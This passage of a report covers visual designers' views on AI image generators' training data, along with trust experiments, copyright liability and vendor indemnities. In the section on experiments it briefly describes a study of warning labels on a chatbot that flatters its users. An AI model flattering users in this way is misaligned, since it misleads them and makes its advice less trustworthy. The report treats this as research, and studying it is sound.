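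In the survey, 80% of respondents agreed that developers should "be required to disclose in detail" the art and images they use for training (48% of all respondents agreed strongly), and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, detailed disclosure means a list of items, which is the fourth of the five levels of disclosure. None of the nine commercial developers compared earlier gets beyond the third. But respondents could agree without giving anything up, and nobody asked them whether they would pay more for a generator with a public list or stop using a favourite one without it.

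About half of the respondents asked for no money for the use of their work in training. The most common answer, at 23%, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 18% would donate their work, and 37% wanted a flat fee or a share of profits.

Photographers who live on commissions are less relaxed. The Association of Photographers, a trade body with mostly British and other European members, surveyed them for a report in January 2026. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 98.4% wanted compensation for past infringements, all wanted transparency about training, and 85.3% wanted developers to ask first instead of leaving owners to opt out. However, Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* puts the response at only about 600 of 3,000 members.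 If a share $r$ of members replied and a share $p$ of those agreed, the share of all members who agree lies between

$$rp\quad\text{and}\quad rp+(1-r)$$

With $r=0.2$ and $p=0.853$, support for opt-in could be anywhere from 17% to 97%. The low end is hard to believe, because it would mean every member who didn't respond prefers opt-outs, but we can't rule it out from the survey alone.

More replies wouldn't necessarily make a survey more representative. The Association of Illustrators tells respondents to *AI and the Future of Illustration*, an online survey they can pass on to colleagues, that it will use the answers in campaigning and that "The more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes." More replies reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when some people are more likely to reply than others. If half of all illustrators are angry about AI and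 they are twice as likely to reply as the rest, about two thirds of the replies will come from angry illustrators, whether there are 300 replies or 30,000.

Both associations also helped publish a report calling for consent, licensing and pay, as Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes. Their interest affects which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, but it doesn't make the answers false, any more than Adobe's interest in selling Firefly does.

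### Differences between professions

Many graphic designers use AI often but also worry about it. A research firm surveyed nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, Britain and Japan for Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026). It found that 41% of graphic designers used AI daily, compared with 34% of illustrators. It also found that 40% of the designers and 48% of the illustrators strongly agreed that developers should not train AI on artists' work without consent. These figures by profession appear to cover only the United States, and "AI" includes chatbots as well as image generators. The survey excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI.

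For each profession, Adobe published only the "strongly agree" answers, so both figures would probably be much higher if they included everyone who agreed. In the largest of Adobe's four attitude groups, 92% opposed training without consent.

In Spain, Massaguer and Alcaraz-Martínez (2025), in *Diseño gráfico e inteligencia artificial*, reached 178 graphic designers through professional associations and universities. 71% used generative AI at work, and 54% used image generators. 65% thought that their profession was not using these tools ethically. An older survey by the software company Santa Cruz Software, which Webdesigner Depot's *98% of Designers Use AI Daily, Only 65% Say It's Ethical* reports, found that 65% of American graphic designers considered AI ethical. (The 98% in that headline said that AI had changed their workflow, which isn't the same as using it daily.)

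Both results can be right, because one question is about how colleagues behave and the other is about the technology. Neither question mentions training data, and a designer who calls AI unethical may be thinking of lost jobs or energy use.

Illustrators are more hostile to AI. Adobe counts 25% of them as sceptical or opposed, compared with 13% of graphic designers. Jiang and colleagues, whose respondents include many illustrators, found that 99% disliked generative AI. They checked portfolios to keep out impostors, but they recruited mostly through the first author's social network, and they warn that a survey about AI's effects on work attracts people with strong negative views. Lovato and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since illustrators in their sample were less likely than others to support compulsory disclosure, but the sample included only nine illustrators.

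The evidence on user-interface designers mostly covers topics other than training data transparency. Artificial Studio (2026) summarises an industry survey in which 80% of designers said that reliable, high-quality output made them keep a tool, and half had shipped code. Designlab's *AI in UX & Product Design* (2026) looks at how more than 200 interface and product designers use AI in their work. The designers came from the community of Designlab itself, which sells courses to such people.

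Interface designers also build generators into products, so a generator with doubtful sources may become a problem for every user of an app, whereas an illustrator's choice of generator affects her own clients. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, cite a Microsoft study in which interface designers who worked with ready-made models lacked the information about training data they needed to use them responsibly.

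Little of the evidence on fine artists is quantitative. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an art-market survey in which a significant proportion of artists and galleries had ethical concerns about training without consent. The galleries didn't agree on what "AI art" meant, so they may not all have been answering the same question.

The table sets the main surveys side by side.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran it | Use of AI | View on sources or ethics |
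|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovato and colleagues, 2023 | 459 artists, 44% professional | University researchers, with foundation and public grants | 48% had made AI art | 80% want compulsory detailed disclosure |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025–26 | 378 professional visual artists | University researchers | 12% use image generators at least sometimes | 99% dislike generative AI |
| Massaguer and Alcaraz-Martínez, published 2025 | 178 graphic designers in Spain | University researchers | 54% use image generators | 65% say the profession doesn't use AI ethically |
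| Adobe, June 2026 | Nearly 2,000 creatives in three countries | Adobe, with outside firms | Daily: 41% of graphic designers, 34% of illustrators | Strongly want consent: 40% of graphic designers, 48% of illustrators |
| Association of Photographers, via PetaPixel, January 2026 | About 600 photographers | The association | Not given | All want transparency, 85% want opt-in |

The last column shows that these surveys rarely isolate training data. Jiang and colleagues measured general dislike, and the Spanish question was about ethics in general. The other three surveys included direct questions about training, but not about how concern over it ranks against fear of losing work. The table also can't show a trend from 2023 to 2026, because each survey put different questions to different people.

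### Whether unease changes what designers do

Some designers act on their concerns. One illustrator and designer told Jiang and colleagues about trying Midjourney and another generator early on, then giving up both after learning that the developers had not asked artists for permission. Another illustrator stopped using Adobe's software altogether for fear that Adobe would train on clients' work. Others gave up because the results weren't good enough. A survey can't always separate these reasons, because it is easier to give up a tool on principle when its results are poor.

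Many more keep using AI despite their doubts. Of the 178 designers in the Spanish survey, 127 used generative AI and 116 thought the profession used it unethically. Those figures add up to 243, so at least 65 designers (37%) gave both answers. In Adobe's largest attitude group, most people used AI at least weekly and 92% opposed training without consent, so at least 42% did both.

They aren't necessarily being hypocritical, since they may use only chatbots or a generator trained only on licensed work, or may consider their own use more careful than their colleagues'. But some feel the conflict. Massaguer and Alcaraz-Martínez interviewed an advertising designer who used AI regularly but sympathised with the creatives whose work had been used to train it without payment. The designer described adapting as a matter of how many contradictions one can tolerate.

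Deadlines make it harder to act on such doubts. Adobe's March 2026 survey covered more than 400 creative professionals and as many marketers, according to *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026). Adobe's report on the survey says that the workload is pushing professionals to "shrug off lingering concerns about AI", which is a convenient interpretation for a company that sells AI tools. Still, a third of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' sample, which was much more hostile to AI, also reported shorter deadlines.

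Habit also affects which tools designers use. The Spanish designers named Photoshop 62 times, Midjourney 50 times and Firefly 33 times. Photoshop was already on most designers' computers, and one interviewee remarked that people use its AI features without noticing, so the lead of Adobe's tools may not be due to where their training data came from. Among standalone tools, designers named Midjourney more often than Firefly, even though Midjourney's founder had admitted to not asking artists for permission.

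In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), beginners said their willingness to use AI features depended on permission and payment, and they asked for visible signs of where the data came from. Only a record of their actual choices could show whether they would refuse a better or cheaper tool that lacked those signs.

### What employers allow and what clients hear

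Employers and clients disagree about generators at least as much as designers do. Of the artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues, about a third said their superiors or clients encouraged AI use, about a third said they discouraged it, and the rest said they did neither. The encouragement came mainly from employers who wanted faster work. One artist's former boss said staff needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company. Freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, confidentiality, quality and reputation, accounted for most of the discouragement.

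Clients' rules vary with the kind of work. An illustrator in the American-led survey said that publishing clients strictly enforced bans while advertising clients were looser. A Spanish illustrator and graphic designer independently said much the same, adding that publishers objected because of rights. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but they work in different markets and had no obvious reason to agree. A designer who works on both book covers and advertisements may therefore have to change tools with the client.

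Clients also bring generated images to designers. A 3D artist who never uses image generators had received AI images from clients as a starting point. Designers who refuse to use generators can therefore still end up working from images made by a generator whose training data is unknown.

None of these surveys reports how often designers tell clients which generator they used. Experiments suggest why some might not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, because others saw their work as less legitimate. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In another experiment, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when the label said "AI-generated".

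Most of these participants weren't clients with a contract and a deadline, and a client who discovers undisclosed AI may react much worse than one who is told in advance. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch with AI art. Artists who don't use AI also come under suspicion, and one now records the making of most pieces as proof. The fox illustrator could record her drawing the same way, but a designer using a generator has no comparable record of the images the model was trained on.

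### Experiments with information about training data

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether information about training data changes trust. They recruited members of the public online and showed them a website called Emotion Reader AI, which supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. After dropping incomplete and inattentive responses, they had 430 participants.

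1. Each participant saw a sample of the training photographs with their labels. One group saw only correct labels. In the other group's sample, half the labels were wrong, so that some happy faces carried the label "sad".
2. Participants rated the credibility of the training data from 1 to 7.
3. Some then saw the system classify four faces correctly. Others saw it get two white faces right and two Black faces wrong, and the rest saw no results.
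4. All of them rated their trust in the system.

Correct labels raised the credibility rating by 3.15 points. The researchers then estimated how much of this carried over to trust by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{indirect effect}=a\times b=3.15\times 0.21\approx 0.66$$

Here $a$ is the effect of correct labels on credibility, and $b$ is the extra trust that went with each extra point of credibility. The 0.66 is for cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable. The effect was 1.46 points for affective trust, a feeling of emotional connection, and 1.97 points for behavioural trust, the willingness to act on the system's results. The effect on behavioural trust is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large given that participants only saw a few pictures on a screen.

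After people saw the system fail on Black faces, credible-looking data no longer had a detectable effect on their cognitive trust (0.04 to 0.05 points). Its effect on behavioural trust shrank but remained between 1.39 and 1.81. The data thus still made people more willing to rely on the system, even though it no longer made them think the system was competent.

The comparison group saw bad labels rather than nothing, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing something is better than disclosing nothing. The researchers also assigned the labels at random but measured credibility without varying it, so the second step of the calculation is a correlation. Above all, label accuracy is a matter of quality, and a developer can accurately label stolen pictures.

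Other experiments address the question indirectly. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* tested 597 people's reactions to signs of racial diversity in the training data and among the people who labelled it, which again concerns bias rather than permission. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) cites research in which certification labels eased people's worries about privacy and data protection more than their worries about performance.

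*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. People who read an explicit warning about the flattery had less moral trust in the chatbot than people who saw no label, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and less trust in its performance, by 0.11. The warnings did little to stop them from following its advice. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect on any of the perceptions studied.

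None of these experiments compares designers who read "trained only on licensed pictures" with designers who read nothing. A proper test would give both groups the same generator and the same outputs, change only the statement about sources, and let them choose a tool for a paid job. It would need a lot of designers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

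$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect of 0.2, similar to those of the flattery warnings, that makes 392 per group. A third group with a vaguer statement would bring the total to nearly 1,200, more than any of the academic surveys above managed to reach.

### Three kinds of trust

A designer who says she trusts a generator may mean that it makes good pictures, that its developer is honest, or that she can use the results without legal trouble. Surveys usually do not distinguish between these meanings.

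Undisclosed training data damages designers' trust in output quality less than other kinds of trust, because they can judge most of that quality by looking. For example, a designer can reject a picture of a five-legged fox without knowing what the generator was trained on. This may explain how a tool with undisclosed sources can become popular in a profession that wants disclosure. But designers can't tell by looking whether a picture is good because it closely follows someone else's.

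Opacity directly harms designers' trust in a developer's honesty, because that trust depends on things they can't observe. Tiana Oreglia, a freelance concept artist, told the San Francisco Public Press that there was "a lot of caginess about what's in those datasets". She had found artwork from her high school years in datasets used to train generators. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant said that an opt-out wouldn't help because developers couldn't be relied on to respect it. Another considered a generator with a consensual dataset more ethical, and likened the difference to tracing someone's drawing versus using a template its maker had offered. Better sourcing would persuade the second participant more easily than the first, who would want proof.

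Designers' trust that a use is legally safe is the hardest kind to base on evidence. Neither good output nor a company's honesty about its training data shows that a use is legally safe. Midjourney, for example, can truthfully admit to using protected work before a court has decided whether that was lawful. Designers therefore rely on substitutes such as a client's ban, an employer's approved list or the word "licensed". A publisher that forbids generators may know no more about their sources than the illustrator does, but it has decided not to take a risk it can't measure.

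What a designer says about an image generator can differ from what she does with it and how much she trusts it. She may admire Midjourney's pictures, doubt the company's candour and still use the tool for mood boards that never leave the studio, where legal safety worries her less. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues argue from 20 interviews that consent, credit and compensation play a nuanced role in what creative workers want. They interviewed writers and programmers as well as visual artists and designers, so only some of the interviews concern pictures.

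### When a vague disclosure raises trust

Emotion Reader AI didn't exist, and Chen and Sundar told their participants afterwards that no AI had classified any faces. The tidy labels had raised trust in a system with no training data, simply because people couldn't check what was behind the screen. Designers are in much the same position when they read a developer's statement about its data sources.

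A statement justifies more trust only if careful developers are likelier to make it than careless ones. Let $C$ mean that a developer was careful about its sources, $\bar C$ that it wasn't, and $s$ that it published a certain statement:

$$P(C\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(s\mid C)\,P(C)+P(s\mid \bar C)\,P(\bar C)}$$

Suppose a designer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would write "we respect creators' rights", reading it should raise her estimate only to 53%. If 60% of careful developers but only 10% of careless ones would name their suppliers and accept an audit, seeing a developer do so should raise her estimate from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the stock sentences that Midjourney and Recraft share are clearly the kind that careless developers would write almost as often as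 careful ones.

Designers may also trust a vague term because they think it answers a related question. "Publicly accessible" describes how a developer could reach a picture, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that the developer was free to use it. "Licensed" may be accurate for the training pictures, but it doesn't describe the next output. A good grade from an outside assessor can mislead in the same way, because assessors give it for a well-completed form.

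Being specific may even hurt developers. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research on news in which detailed disclosures about AI led readers to check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though they had said they preferred detail. If designers react the same way, a developer that names the websites it took images from could look worse than one that writes a warm paragraph about creativity. False reassurance can also backfire. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made pictures, people lost trust in the labels after coming across wrong ones. A developer's empty promise about sources is much less likely to lose trust this way, because designers can hardly ever detect a false statement about a billion pictures, whereas they can sometimes spot a mislabelled one.

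## Legal liability, client contracts and indemnities

Suppose a tea company pays a freelance designer $3,000 for a packaging illustration. She types "fox reading under a lamp, warm colours" into an image generator, adds the brand name and sends the file, and the company prints 20,000 boxes. Two months later, the illustrator of a fox poster the designer has never seen complains that the box copies it, down to the crooked book and the folds in the lampshade.

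The complaint raises two legal questions: whether the generator's developer could lawfully train on the poster, and whether the tea box infringes the illustrator's copyright. The answers can differ, because a lawfully trained generator can still produce an infringing fox, and most foxes from an unlawfully trained one will infringe nobody's copyright. But *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025), a legal article that follows generative AI from dataset to output, notes that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the training data was assembled.

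### Whether the developer could train on the poster

In the United States, whether developers can legally train on copyrighted work without permission depends on fair use, and no court has yet decided that question for an image generator. The two main rulings on generative AI came from California in June 2025, and both concern books. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated on 17 November 2026, sets out how they differ. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge also found fair use, even though Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, but he criticised the plaintiffs for bringing too little evidence of harm to the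 market for their books.

The judges in *Kadrey* and *Bartz* disagreed about whether competition from new, non-infringing AI books is a harm that could weigh against a developer. The *Kadrey* judge thought it could. This matters a lot to illustrators, because generators compete with them mainly through new pictures.

On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine with the help of thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from the research service Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate decision on AI training and fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that this wasn't fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used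 its material for a very similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's tool wasn't generative and only returned passages from existing court opinions. A stock agency suing a developer will presumably quote her reasoning on competition and purpose, while the developer will quote her remarks on how Ross's tool worked.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, concludes that some training is fair use and some isn't. The Office is most doubtful about commercial developers who use vast numbers of works, especially illegally obtained ones, to make content that competes with the originals. Courts don't have to follow the Office. The Trump administration thinks that training doesn't violate copyright, and in September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

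In the EU, the exception for text and data mining may cover training on work whose owner hasn't opted out, but by early December 2026 the Court of Justice had not ruled on how far that exception extends to generative models. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trained a model there would probably need a licence. No British court has confirmed this, because Getty dropped its training claim.

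A ruling against the developer wouldn't automatically make the tea box unlawful. The designer is more directly exposed to claims over training if she downloads a model and runs it on her own computer. The Copyright Office argues that a model able to reproduce a picture from a short prompt must contain that picture in some form, so copying the model's parameters could infringe, even for someone who had no part in the training. The High Court in London rejected a similar argument from Getty Images about Stable Diffusion in November 2025, and Getty is appealing. The argument wouldn't apply to a designer who uses Midjourney in a browser, because she doesn't copy the parameters.

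### Whether the tea box infringes the poster

Under American law, an illustrator who sues for infringement of her poster must prove that someone copied it and that the result is substantially similar to it. Usually nobody witnesses the copying, so owners often prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share details that suggest copying.

Evidence that a human designer had access to the poster might be that it hung in a library she visits. For a generator, the Congressional Research Service explains, the evidence might be proof that the program trained on the work. If the generator was an early version of Stable Diffusion, an entry in LAION's list would help the illustrator show this. A summary that gives the sources as ".com, .org, and .net" would hardly help her. She could still argue that the crooked book and the lampshade are so similar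 that coincidence is implausible, since American courts can infer copying from similarity alone if it is striking enough.

Secrecy about training data can also hurt the designer. Independent creation is a complete defence to a copyright claim, and an illustrator who draws by hand can support it with sketches. The designer of the tea box has a prompt but no way to show that the poster was missing from the training data. If the poster's illustrator sues, she may get the developer to hand over the records that the designer couldn't get by asking.

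The test for substantial similarity is loose. Some courts compare the "total concept and feel" of two works, while others ask whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart. Courts also consider how much of the original was copied and how important that part was. Anyone can use the idea of a fox reading under a lamp, or a general style of flat colours and thick outlines, but not the particular fox with its pose and crooked book. Well-known characters carry more risk because copyright sometimes protects a character separately from the film or book it appears in, which is why the studios' complaint against Midjourney features so many of them.

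In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute over furniture, that infringement depends on whether the later object recognisably reproduces the creative elements of the earlier one, not on whether the two make the same overall impression. Under British law, the test is whether someone copied a substantial part of the earlier work. Both systems cover indirect copying, and under the British statute it doesn't matter whether the intermediate steps were themselves infringements. A designer in London therefore can't rely on the developer having trained the model lawfully in another country.

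### A designer who never saw the original

No American court has directly decided whether a user is liable when a generator gives her an infringing picture, according to National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (17 March 2026). The Congressional Research Service doesn't mention such a decision in its November update either. The Copyright Office says near-exact outputs probably infringe, but leaves the question of who is liable to a later part of its report.

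Copyright infringement doesn't require intent. An appeals court held in 1978 that a defendant may be liable for copying from a third party who had copied from the plaintiff. If an image generator is treated as the third party, a designer who uses its output may have copied the plaintiff's work without seeing it.

Her best defence is that she didn't do the copying. In cases about automated systems, American courts have looked for "volition", meaning that someone's own act caused the copy. A 2008 decision on video recorders attributed it to the person who presses the button, which could count against the designer. But someone using a photocopier knows what it will reproduce, whereas she couldn't have predicted this fox. The Copyright Office compares someone who writes prompts to a client who gives an artist general directions, so it denies copyright in pictures made from prompts alone. The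 National Law Review suggests that the same lack of control could protect her, since it may mean she didn't infringe. A prompt that named the illustrator or described the poster in detail would badly weaken this argument.

Even if the defence works, it covers only the generation of the image. Copyright owners also control further copying and distribution. The designer saved the file and sent it to the client, the tea company, which printed it 20,000 times and sold the boxes. These acts were all deliberate. The illustrator therefore seems to have the stronger argument over the packaging, and her easiest target may be the tea company, which made the most copies despite knowing the least about the generator.

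In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The case was about answers on a screen, so it doesn't settle who would be liable if a user printed the lyrics on a box.

### What the designer promises the client

The designer's contract with the tea company can make her pay even if no court ever finds that she infringed anything. Wording varies, but these are common clauses in design contracts:

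| Clause | What the designer promises | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | She created the illustration and copied nobody | Partly; she knows what she drew and typed |
| Non-infringement | The illustration violates no one's rights | No |
| Transfer of copyright | The company will own the copyright | Only for the parts she made herself |
| No AI | She used no generative AI | Mostly, though AI features in editing software and stock pictures can slip through |
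| Approved tools | She used only generators on the client's list | Yes |
| Licensed tools | She used only generators trained on licensed work | No; she can only repeat the developer's statement |
| Indemnity | She will cover the company's losses from a complaint | Nothing to check, since it is a promise to pay |

The non-infringement clause poses the greatest risk to designers. As usually written, it has no exception for a designer who acted carefully, so an honest mistake breaches it just as deliberate copying does. Human illustrators can't be completely certain their work complies either, because they may unknowingly reproduce a picture they half-remember, but they know roughly what they have looked at. Designers who use a closed generator have less basis for certainty because they don't know what it was trained on.

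The indemnity often covers more than the warranty, because many contracts apply it to any claim that *alleges* infringement. Under that wording, the designer pays the tea company's legal fees even if the illustrator's complaint fails.

The transfer of copyright can also fail if the designer doesn't legally count as the image's author. The Copyright Office takes the view that prompts alone don make anyone an author, although it registers works that combine AI material with a person's own contribution. A challenge to one of its refusals is still in court. If the Office is right, the designer may have copyright to transfer only in the lettering and layout, and a rival tea company could reuse the fox alone without infringing the client's copyright.

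A freelancer who signs the standard clause promising a client that the work doesn't infringe anyone's rights takes on a risk that OpenAI and Adobe decline in their own terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, disclaim any warranty of non-infringement. Adobe's *Generative AI Product Specific Terms* (2026) disclaim any implied warranty that Firefly's output won't violate someone's rights, although Adobe's *Deliver business results with confidence using Firefly generative AI* describes Firefly to businesses as "commercially safe".

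The designer can ask for narrower wording, such as "To the designer's knowledge, the illustration does not infringe," which she can honestly promise. She can replace "licensed tools only" with the generator's name and version and a link to the developer's statement. She can also ask to cap her liability, typically at the fee. A client may reasonably refuse all of this, since it knows even less about the generator than she does. In that case, one of them must accept the risk or they must use a human illustrator.

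### What developers promise their customers

Some developers offer an indemnity alongside these disclaimers. It commits the developer to pay some of the costs if someone claims that a picture isn't lawful, but it doesn't guarantee that it is.

Adobe's terms of 23 April 2026 limit the Firefly indemnity to customers of Creative Cloud for teams or for enterprise who have also bought the Pro Plus or Edition 4 plan. A freelancer with an individual subscription is not covered. Enterprise customers should also check the separate licensing terms that took effect on 31 July (Adobe, 2026).

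Adobe will defend qualifying customers against claims that their use of an output infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, but it will pay at most $10,000 per picture or set of related claims. That cap is low for an American copyright case. If the owner registered the work in time, a court can award up to $30,000 for one infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, excluding legal fees.

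The feature also has to be on Adobe's list. Adobe (2024) lists Text to Image and Generative Fill among the covered Firefly features, for instance, but excludes anything marked as beta. The cover starts only when the user downloads or exports the picture.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, give an output indemnity to customers of the API (which lets other software use its models) and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. ChatGPT Business, which a small studio might choose, appears in the same section but is not listed among the products covered.

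| | Adobe Firefly | OpenAI, API and Enterprise group | OpenAI, individual account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets an indemnity | Teams and enterprise customers on two plans | Customers in those groups | Nobody; business users must indemnify OpenAI |
| Limit | $10,000 | None in the service terms; the main agreement may set one | OpenAI's total liability is a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater |
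| Edited or combined pictures | No cover for claims that arise from the edit or combination | No cover if the customer modified the picture or combined it with other companies' products | No cover |
| Uploaded references | No cover if the upload alone would have caused the claim | No cover if the customer had no right to use the upload | User promises that she has the rights |
| Trademarks | Covered | No cover for use in trade | No cover |

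Designers rarely deliver a generated picture unedited, and editing it can remove their indemnity cover. Adobe excludes claims that *arise from* a modification, even one made with its own software, or from combining the picture with other material. The designer could argue that the illustrator's complaint arises from the fox, which was in the raw output, and not from the brand name she added. Adobe could answer that the complaint arises from the packaging as a whole, and it also excludes claims that arise from the context in which someone uses an output. OpenAI's wording is stricter because it removes the cover whenever the customer modified the output, without requiring that the edit caused the problem. She should keep the untouched file under either policy, since it is her only proof that the resemblance was there before she changed anything.

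OpenAI also withdraws its indemnity if the customer "knew or should have known" that the output was likely to infringe. A designer who finds a closely matching image in a search and delivers the output anyway loses that protection. One who doesn't search may still be told later that she should have known. It is sensible to run an image search, keep a record of the results and discard any output that looks too close to an existing work.

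Other developers have made very different promises. When Getty launched its generator in September 2023, it advertised an indemnity with no cap. That same month, Microsoft promised to protect paying business customers who left its safety filters on. In October, Google announced two separate promises to cloud customers, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about outputs. Midjourney offered users no indemnity in its 2024 terms, and warned that it would recover any money it lost through a user's knowing infringement. Companies revise these terms often, so a designer needs to read the version in force on the day she makes the picture and keep a copy.

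### Other companies' models inside the Firefly app

Adobe's Firefly app offers models from other companies alongside Adobe's own, which are also called Firefly. A designer can generate one image with Adobe's model and the next with Google's, from the same menu and on the same bill, but the Firefly indemnity covers only Adobe's models. For other models, the terms for third-party services generally apply.

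Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) makes one exception by extending an indemnity to some partner models, but only for customers whose plan refers to that document. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), effective 8 May, limits the indemnity to image and video models from Google and OpenAI, and only under certain paid licences. It doesn't cover previews, betas or models from other companies, such as Black Forest Labs.

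The supplemental cover is also narrower than the ordinary Firefly indemnity in some ways. It applies only to unmodified output, requires a formal legal proceeding (a letter of complaint is not enough), and excludes claims that the customer's commercial use violates a trademark. These conditions make it poorly suited to a packaging illustration with a brand name on it. In Adobe's Firefly Creative Production service, customers can also connect outside tools through their own accounts, but Adobe offers no protection for what those tools generate.

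Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* quotes an Adobe spokesperson as saying that customers who want safe content explore ideas with partner models and then switch to Firefly models for production. The article expresses hope that this is true and that no customer is taking a legal risk by accident. The doubt seems justified, because clients often approve the exploratory version. A designer who then uploads that version to a Firefly model as a reference still carries the legal risk, since Adobe's indemnity excludes claims that the uploaded picture would have caused by itself.

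### Who pays for the tea boxes

Suppose the tea company settles with the illustrator for $25,000 and spends $15,000 on lawyers and another $20,000 on destroying and reprinting the boxes. Its contract with the designer contains a full indemnity with no cap, so the company bills her $60,000.

If she made the fox on an individual ChatGPT account, she pays all of it. If OpenAI were liable to her at all, it would owe her at most $240, a year's fees at $20 a month. As a freelancer she probably also counts as a business, so if the illustrator had sued OpenAI too, OpenAI could have asked her to cover its costs.

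If she used Firefly on a qualifying plan, her share is

$$D=L-\min(C,K)$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, $C$ is the part of it that the indemnity covers, and $K$ is the cap. Adobe pays only what a court awards or Adobe agrees to in a written settlement, so $C$ is at most the $25,000 that went to the illustrator. With a cap of $10,000, the designer still owes $50,000. Without the cap, she would owe $35,000, because the indemnity doesn't cover the reprinting or the client's own lawyers.

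The table adds a few variations, including a contract that limits what the designer owes the company to her $3,000 fee.

| Generator and contract | Developer pays | Designer pays | Tea company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual account | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| OpenAI API, after she edited the picture | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Firefly, individual subscription | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Firefly, qualifying plan, Adobe accepts the claim | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
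| Firefly, qualifying plan, Adobe blames the added brand name | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| ChatGPT, individual account, fee cap in the client contract | $0 | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| Firefly, qualifying plan, Adobe accepts, fee cap in the client contract | $10,000 | $3,000 | $47,000 |

The amounts are invented, but they suggest the designer should spend at least as much effort on her client contract as on her choice of generator. Switching to a licensed-only generator with an indemnity saves her at most $10,000. The fee cap saves her $57,000, but only by moving the loss to the client.

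The fee cap doesn't bind the illustrator, who never signed the contract and can sue the designer directly. The designer may also have too little money to pay, in which case the tea company bears the loss regardless of the contract's terms.

Adobe's $10,000 is less certain than it looks in the table. Adobe covers claims about the use of the picture by its customer or the customer's affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership. The tea company is neither, so Adobe may not cover a claim that concerns only the tea company's printing of the picture. The claim also has to arrive while the designer's agreement with Adobe is in force, and packaging can stay on shelves long after a freelancer cancels a subscription. If the tea company settles before the designer tells Adobe about the claim, Adobe can refuse to pay, because its conditions give it control of the defence and any settlement.

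### Why a licensed-only generator can still infringe

Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, acknowledged in a company brochure that Firefly might produce a picture too close to someone else's. Rao promised that Adobe would indemnify Firefly's output "if it looks like someone else's work" and infringes copyright. The brochure also says the indemnity covers all outputs, which seems to conflict with the exclusions in the current terms.

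A generator trained only on licensed images could copy the fox in several ways. A stranger might have uploaded the poster to a stock image site as his own work. An openly licensed photograph of the library's events room might show the poster on the wall. Or the illustrator might have sold the poster to a stock image site herself. That sale could allow the developer to train on the poster, but it wouldn't necessarily allow a tea company to print a near-copy.

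Licensed data should lower the risk of a copyright claim, mainly because the developer knows more about its pictures and can remove a problematic one once somebody reports it. It could also help a designer in court. If an illustrator claimed that an image made with Firefly copied her poster, and Adobe could show that the poster was never in the training data, she would lose her main evidence of access, unless the designer had seen the poster elsewhere. But only Adobe can search that data, and its public summary names one dataset and one website.

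An indemnity doesn't tell the designer where an image came from. Rao explained that Adobe made the promise "because we know where we got it", but the customer isn't given that information. Adobe can settle with the illustrator without showing the designer its records, and she must not make admissions about the claim without Adobe's written consent. If the tea company asks her where the fox came from, she can't answer, and she needs Adobe's permission even to concede that it looks copied.

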